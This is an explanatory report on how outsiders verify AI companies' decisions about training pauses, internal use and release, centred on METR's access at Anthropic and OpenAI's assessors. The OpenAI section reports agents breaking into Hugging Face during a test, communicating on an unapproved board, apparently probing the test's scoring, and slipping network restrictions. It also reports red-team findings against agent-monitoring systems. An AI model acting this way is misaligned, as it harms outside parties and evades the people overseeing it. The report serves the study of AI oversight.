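# Independent verification of frontier AI development decisions by outside bodies

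## What it means to verify a decision in AI development

Independent verification of AI development decisions means that an outside person or body checks what an AI company or government claims to have decided about its most advanced AI systems. The outside party is called the verifier, and the company or government is called the inspected party. A company may claim that it paused a training run, that it kept a model away from its own engineers until safety tests were complete, or that a human approved a release. Outsiders see little of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' disclosures of how far they have handed research to AI agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own metrics.

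Most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system, and companies have to disclose little about what they build and use internally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). However, California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to describe how they have used a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither text specifies what information about internal use a developer must give. Whether the EU's AI Act itself covers internal use remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

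### How companies build and use frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, so the standard rises as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for training compute, the processing power used to train a system. A promise about "frontier models" is therefore hard to check until the company names the models.

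An AI model is a network of numerical settings, or weights, and a training run is the long computation that adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. During a run, engineers save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, return to after a fault or use to start a new run.

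Post-training then refines the model. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's outputs and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During 2025 a growing share of capability gains came from post-training and from using more compute when running the model, so a company that paused only pre-training could still make its models considerably more capable.

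Internal use is a company's use of a model it built, for example to write code, generate training data or test other models. Release makes the model available to people outside the company, through an online service or as downloadable weights. A model can be both released and used internally, so Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the task. A model counts if it does privileged work such as AI research inside the company, even if customers can also buy access to it.

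### The decisions and the traces they leave

A development decision is a choice to start, enlarge, pause, resume, use internally or release an AI system, or to let AI systems do AI research. Pistillo and colleagues also count weakening the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Chief executives, chief scientists, and safety and security committees still make the most consequential choices, but agents are taking over other work. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its AI research work that its AI system Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

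Each decision leaves traces, though often of something other than what a verifier most wants to know.

| Decision | Likely traces | What the traces leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Start or enlarge a training run | Chip allocation, job logs, power use, checkpoints, approval emails | What the run is for, if its label is vague |
| Pause or resume a run | A stop order, a gap in the job logs, chips moved to other work | Whether the work continued elsewhere |
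| Use a model internally | Access permissions, usage logs, staff knowledge | How heavily staff rely on the model |
| Hand research to AI systems | Agent transcripts, records of code review | Whether the human reviewer understood what he or she approved |
| Release a model | Test reports, release checklists, a sign-off | Whether the test results affected the sign-off |

Brundage and colleagues list many of these records among the things an auditor might ask for, along with board minutes, escalation threads and signed statements by management. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider evidence beyond documents, from power meters, devices that intercept data between chips, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

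Each of these sources has a different weakness. A job log sits on the inspected party's own machines, where an engineer with the right permissions may be able to alter it. A power meter controlled by someone else is harder to falsify, but it measures how heavily the chips were used and reveals little about what they were used for. People know more than a log or meter records, but whistleblowing depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

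Staff may also be coming to know less about what AI agents do. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. An engineer who has not read the transcripts cannot tell an interviewer what the agents did.

### What was decided, whether it happened, and why

The statement "We stopped training this model because it was unsafe" contains three claims: that someone with authority decided to stop, that the training did stop, and that safety was the reason. A verifier has to check each one separately because the evidence for each is different.

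A decision usually has a date, an author and a record, such as minutes or an approval email. Whether the company carried it out depends on what its machines did, which may not match the record. Engineers may keep a training run going for some days after an order to stop it, or a run may halt because of a hardware fault and managers may announce a pause afterwards.

The reasons for a decision are the hardest part to check because no machine records them. Chips go idle in the same way whether executives feared the model, ran short of money or had got what they wanted from the training run. Members of a committee can also agree to a pause for different reasons. Documents help less than one might expect because the people who write them know who may later read them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to learn how a company produces its documents and what incentives the writers faced.

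Financial auditors face a similar difficulty. Under an archived standard of the PCAOB, the body that oversees audits of US public companies, an auditor who cannot find enough other evidence of management's plan or intent obtains a written statement from management. Such a statement is an attestation, a formal declaration by the inspected party that something it told the verifier is true. It is useful because outsiders can hold someone responsible for a lie, but the auditor still has only management's word for the intent.

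A verifier can narrow down the possible reasons for a pause in training. If managers attribute the pause to a fault in their monitoring, the verifier would expect to find an incident report from before the pause, engineers who worked on the repair during it, and a test that the repair had to pass before training resumed. If none of this exists, the stated reason is probably false, or at least was not the main one. Another motive may still have been decisive even if all of it exists.

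### Verification, testing, auditing and monitoring

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, the Board applies this to claims about training runs, safety tests, evaluation results, the uses of a finished model and the amount of compute, on the condition that the check does not compromise the system's security or the developer's proprietary information. Brundage and colleagues define verification more narrowly, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their definition suits decisions better because someone must first write the claim down, while the Board's makes plain that a second party does the checking. A usable definition combining the two is that verification means someone other than the party concerned checks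 whether a stated claim or commitment is true.

The Board considers current techniques for studying the inner workings of AI models inadequate for proving anything about those workings to other parties. It thinks other properties can be checked now or soon, including the amount, allocation and location of compute, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety-testing procedures. Decisions to train or pause are largely decisions about how to allocate compute, so verifying them is more promising than verifying claims about a model's inner workings.

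Capability testing measures what a model can do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 news report, explains that evaluators pose questions or set up scenarios and analyse the responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make the results informative outside the test setting. Even a perfect test would leave most development decisions unexamined, since a model's poor score at hacking, for example, does not show whether its developer paused the next training run.

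An audit is broader than verification. The auditor checks specific claims and also judges the company's practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can support:

- Limited assurance takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs, on a loose estimate, $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value.
- Moderate assurance takes months and rests mainly on direct evidence, but still cannot detect an undisclosed training run.
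- High assurance takes years and could detect major hidden runs if the accounting of compute were good enough. Auditors would review large training runs and deployments as the company decided on them.
- Very high assurance is meant to withstand deliberate deception, of the kind a state might attempt under a treaty.

In January 2026, only limited assurance was judged to be achievable immediately, with high assurance possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. An ordinary audit at that time could therefore have endorsed a company's safety documents while missing an entire training run.

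Continuous monitoring means continually checking for changes that would invalidate an earlier finding. Verifying a promise that covers a period requires something like it, because an inspector who visits only on the first and last days of a two-week pause has not observed the days in between.

### From declaration to consequence

Verification begins with a declaration, in which the inspected party states what it did or will do, precisely enough that the statement could turn out false. The verifier then needs access to places, records and people so that it can gather evidence and reach a finding based on it. The last step is the consequence, which is whatever someone with power does about the finding. Weakness in any step limits what the others can achieve.

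A company can be truthful about every run it declares and still leave one off the list. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must therefore check both that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the problem of confirming that nothing important is missing.

Verifiers currently have the least leverage over access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but it got four. NPR reported that, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more.

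If the inspected party refuses access outright, the verifier may have no direct evidence of a breach. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where refusal to cooperate can itself support a presumption of violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach of procedure. Such a rule would work only if the parties have agreed beforehand which requests the inspected party must grant.

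### An invented pause

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, announces that it did no reinforcement-learning training on its two largest models from 1 to 14 March, because its monitoring had failed to detect agents leaving their test environment. OpenAI announced real pauses in 2026.

| Link | What the verifier would need to see | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The names of both models and any variants, exact start and end times, exceptions, and all runs active on 28 February | Whether Tarn worded the pause to exclude the work it valued most |
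| Access | An inventory of owned and rented chips, job logs, stored checkpoints, and staff willing to talk | Chips that appear in no inventory |
| Evidence of the decision | Dated minutes, the stop order and the engineers' replies | Exceptions that managers agreed aloud |
| Evidence that training stopped | Job logs, a sample of the code behind them, checkpoints, and power readings | Training on a copy of the model elsewhere |
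| Evidence of the reason | The incident report, records of the repair, and separate interviews with those who decided | Other motives, and how much each weighed |
| Finding | The verifier's reasoning and its unresolved doubts, in writing | Whether another verifier would have concluded the same |
| Consequence | A prior agreement on who receives the finding and must act | Whether anyone will act |

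The verifier would naturally start with the job logs, but could easily misread them. In both reinforcement learning and ordinary evaluation, a model produces answers and software scores them, but only reinforcement learning then changes the weights. A job labelled "evaluation" could therefore be training, so the verifier would have to read the code of some jobs or find out whether they produced new weights. The verifier could also compare checkpoints. If the run that resumed on 15 March started from weights identical to those of 28 February, it did not build on any training in between. Tarn could still have trained a copy on other machines, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get round checks on hardware.

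The verifier can use arithmetic to bound how much computing Tarn might have hidden on the chips it declared. If Tarn has 100,000 chips, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours over 14 days (100,000 × 24 × 14). Tarn accounts for 32.6 million: 19 million serving customers, 10 million on pre-training, 2 million on evaluations and 1.6 million idle. The missing million is 3% of the total. It could be a bookkeeping error, but it is also enough to keep nearly 3,000 chips busy for all 14 days (1,000,000 ÷ 336). Whether that is enough for a useful amount of the paused training depends on the models, so the verifier should decide before seeing the figures how large a gap it will tolerate. Technical checks on the chips might shrink the gap.

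With this evidence, the verifier could report that Tarn ordered the pause on 28 February, that it found no prohibited training on the declared chips, that 3% of the compute remained unexplained, and that the incident report was consistent with the stated reason for the pause. It could not certify that Tarn paused for the sake of safety, or that two weeks without reinforcement learning made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues write that, for technical rules in general, someone must show in a separate analysis that compliance serves the rule's purpose.

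### Seven questions for every case

The example assumed a competent verifier and left out the terms on which it worked. Those terms determine how far outsiders can rely on its finding. Answering seven questions establishes the terms, whether the inspected party is an AI company, a chemical plant or an army.

1. Who chooses the verifier? A company with a free choice can shop for a lenient one.
2. Who pays it? Payment need not be money. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage a "cordial relationship" with them, according to NPR, although it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies.
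3. What may it see? The answer covers records, machines and premises, and also how much notice the inspected party gets.
4. Whom may it question? An engineer may speak less freely with a manager in the room.
5. What may it publish? Brundage and colleagues would allow redaction, the removal of sensitive information before publication, while boards and in some cases regulators receive the full text. Much then depends on who decides what is sensitive.
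6. Who settles disputes? The two sides may disagree about access, about facts or about a redaction, and if the inspected party has the last word it can block an unwelcome finding.
7. What follows a bad finding? It may lead to a correction, a fine, a halt to training or the end of an agreement, or the inspected party may simply file the report away.

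## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own staff have. The six are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company and use its internal systems. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of updates.

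### From a pledge to an agreement

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also proposed that the leading companies take in outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

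On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the companies agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described the accord as voluntary and listed an external auditor among its provisions. A voluntary accord gives an evaluator no legal right to enter a company, so METR's access depended on what it could negotiate.

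The hardest part of the negotiation was publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The conflict is hard to resolve because the same fact about a model can help a competitor and be important for judging the model's danger.

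METR published its own terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

### What METR may see and publish

The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings, but it can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

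Press accounts differ on how the agreement treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Reuters reported that all three remain off limits to METR. An earlier Reuters story, published as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead gives them as examples of what Anthropic may redact, as does UA.News. The difference matters because evaluators who have seen the architecture can take it into account even if the details are never published, but otherwise they must accept the company's description.

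Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow review | What a narrowly scoped investigation requires | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Wider review | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Employee-like access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Similar to a wider review |

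SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the narrowest access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

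### The seven questions

Anthropic chose METR as the verifier. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent, so they cannot hold its shares or receive its funding. However, Anthropic decides who meets those conditions.

Donors fund METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use of their models), as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing Anthropic's goodwill would therefore put METR's access and tokens from the company at risk, but not its budget.

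The third question is what the verifier may see. In this case, access covers a broad range of systems, though it is uncertain for the three sensitive categories. The verifier can see at most roughly what the risk assessment teams can see.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but this does not oblige anyone to answer. It also falls short of the private interviews METR had requested, because employees who are willing to talk may still be careful in front of a manager.

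METR may publish without approval, subject to the redactions. Its right to object to a redaction matters a good deal because readers who know that something important is missing can give the conclusion less weight.

No neutral party settles disagreements between Anthropic and METR about redactions. Anthropic decides what to remove, and METR can complain. The possibility of a complaint gives Anthropic a reason to keep its redactions defensible, but readers who cannot see the redacted passage cannot tell who is right.

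The announced terms do not require Anthropic to act on an unfavorable finding, and METR cannot stop a training run or delay a release. Any consequence has to come from customers, investors, lawmakers or Anthropic's own managers responding to METR's findings.

### The assessment of 5 November

METR's most detailed published work at Anthropic began before the October agreement and under different terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR considers the question important because a large speed-up could bring extreme and risky capabilities suddenly.

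METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave the evaluators internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

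METR measured the speed of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR then compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
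| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's calculation with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier speed, a year brings as much progress as 22.8 months did before (12 × 1.9), which is why METR said Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who measured only released models would have seen less acceleration.

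The range from 1.1 to 2.9 matters because there is hardly any acceleration at 1.1. The result therefore depends on analysts' choices as well as on noise in the data. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team.

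METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its former speed, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0 and everything else for 0.2. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

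Employees' own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they said in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with Anthropic's most capable internal model as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet do the most important work by itself, though METR saw signs that it might soon contribute more.

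METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR lacked confidence in this conclusion.

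On the same day, METR published a companion review of the claim in Anthropic's public August risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described a factor above two as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat).

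In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the longer report, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

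### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know METR's answer but cannot retrace much of the reasoning behind it. For example, the finding about bottlenecks bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outside economists and engineers cannot check it for mistakes.

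The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself considered ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could well speed it up elsewhere. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any good evidence on the subject, and Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, decided for itself whether it justified the redactions. A second verifier with access to the full report could have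 tested the reasoning without making the evidence public.

The redaction rules also differed from the October agreement. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The rules were looser still in an earlier assessment of several companies, where METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, and evidence about what drives faster research does not obviously fit any of the three that Anthropic named. The first report by the embedded evaluators will show how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

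### Too few, too friendly, too easy to remove

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed.

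The November assessment suggests that a small team can answer a narrow question. It took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to establish that a public report understated the acceleration. Six people working full time on nothing else would have about 312 person-weeks a year, enough for eleven such assessments. Krell is right about completeness, though, because a team that picks eleven questions a year cannot certify that nothing important happened outside them.

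Reuters reported experts' concern that companies choose their own evaluators. METR's record is the best answer to that concern. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the company's use of a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. This is good evidence that METR is frank, but it does little to show that the next evaluator would be, because an evaluator that wants the highest level of access depends on the company to grant it.

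Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can also end it. The terms of METR's earlier assessment of several companies allowed any of them to withdraw partway through for any reason. Expelling METR now would be embarrassing after Amodei's public pledge, and people would ask what the evaluators had found. Gradually narrowing METR's access would attract less attention, and the main protection against this is METR's request to be open about limits on access.

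Companies also have a legitimate worry about access, because any information an evaluator holds can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Having METR's staff work on Anthropic's laptops may reduce this risk, but it also lets the company being inspected control the verifier's equipment.

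### Whether METR checks decisions

The agreed subjects of METR's work are risks, incidents and practices. Practices can include how Anthropic decides to release a model or enlarge a training run, so METR could report on such a decision. But the announced terms do not list decisions for METR to verify or require Anthropic to notify METR before making such a decision.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra doubts that much verification is possible yet, arguing that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. This argument is persuasive for a claim such as "our model will not undermine human control", but less so for a claim that a training run stopped, because job logs and checkpoints can largely settle that.

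METR has already seen some of the relevant evidence. Its November report gives code names for three unreleased models and the months their training runs ended, the last in September or October. Outsiders would not normally learn such dates. In the companion review, METR also compared a statement Anthropic had published with private records, as a verifier of decisions would have to do.

Neither document shows whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay. The growth rate METR reported is based on a year of benchmark scores, and its assessment ended less than seven weeks after the essay appeared. Amodei's appeal was also too general to verify. A promise to train no model above a stated amount of compute before a stated date, for example, would be specific enough.

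Even with such a promise, METR would see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see. If executives kept something from those teams, the six evaluators would be unlikely to learn of it unless someone told them.

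## OpenAI's four outside assessors

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a hacking test run by OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face could confirm the break-in from its own systems, but only OpenAI had records of what the agents had done beforehand.

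Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development than the version evaluators usually receive. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, had an interest in saying so because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing still holds, since an evaluator who first sees a model shortly before release cannot observe what the model did inside the company months earlier.

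### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the breach. Two came from METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments, and one came from Redwood Research. OpenAI initially gave them two days at its offices and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

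They published their findings on 26 August. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have established any of this without access. To read all 70,000 messages and files during six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong or overconfident. Such errors probably weaken the finding about motive more than the count of agents involved, because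 the finding about motive depends on interpreting what those agents wrote.

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

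### Pauses on OpenAI's word

OpenAI also said on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

Outsiders could check little beyond the fact that OpenAI had made these announcements. To test the two-week pause, a verifier would need the job logs and a rule for deciding which runs were "deployment-focused", since a company that applies the label afterwards can exclude any run it chooses. The delayed run would be easier to check. A run has no checkpoints until it begins, so the date of the first one would show whether OpenAI had waited. The two researchers testing the monitoring system did not provide such a check, because their task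 did not include auditing training and they finished a week before the announcement.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a web browser. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued any training that involved no tools, although press reports described the announcement as a pause in training. A verifier would have to establish which meaning applies and get a list of the models before checking any logs.

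Press accounts also differed on the reason for the pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. Outsiders had a better chance of confirming the incidents than the pause, because website owners can check their own logs, while stopping a training run leaves no trace on anyone else's computers. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the company itself would decide when it had met that condition.

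### Three dismissals

Employees could have told outsiders whether a pause was real. On 1 October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

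The three denied breaking company policy or sharing confidential data. Elbadil's *باحثو OpenAI المفصولون ينكرون المخالفات ويحذرون من تقييد النقاش* gives their accounts:

- Korbak believed he had followed professional norms by working with outside safety evaluators to build trust.
- Balesni had been working on how to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said he removed all sensitive details before sharing anything outside the company.
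- Wang said the official reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email by mistake. She had access to the account for recruitment, had repeatedly asked OpenAI to remove it, and told the executive at once.

Contact with outsiders was therefore at issue for Korbak and Balesni but, by her own account, not for Wang. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, says that all three believed OpenAI had really dismissed them for advocating safety. He adds that most outside commentators believed them.

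In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, OpenAI said the three researchers' dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter to the board and several company committees. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to using them.

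Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not made the further breach public. Wang warned that employees who work with outside groups may now fear for their jobs, and this fear is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases. According to the researchers, the Hugging Face investigation had also forced the company to write policies as it went along. Employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say less.

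### The agreements of 16 November

The rules became more explicit on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four assessors. The pilots all concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) or the protections OpenAI relies on if they do not.

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
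| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models to find faults during training | Internal models and systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only provisionally | A sample of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

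Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that models do not attempt it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

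Apollo can confirm or refute these claims because they are written down, an advantage that METR's broader brief at Anthropic lacks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this approach in September. But some claims need more evidence than others. Apollo can learn what a training run encouraged by examining that run alone. To confirm that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, it would need records of all that use, or at least a sample it had drawn itself.

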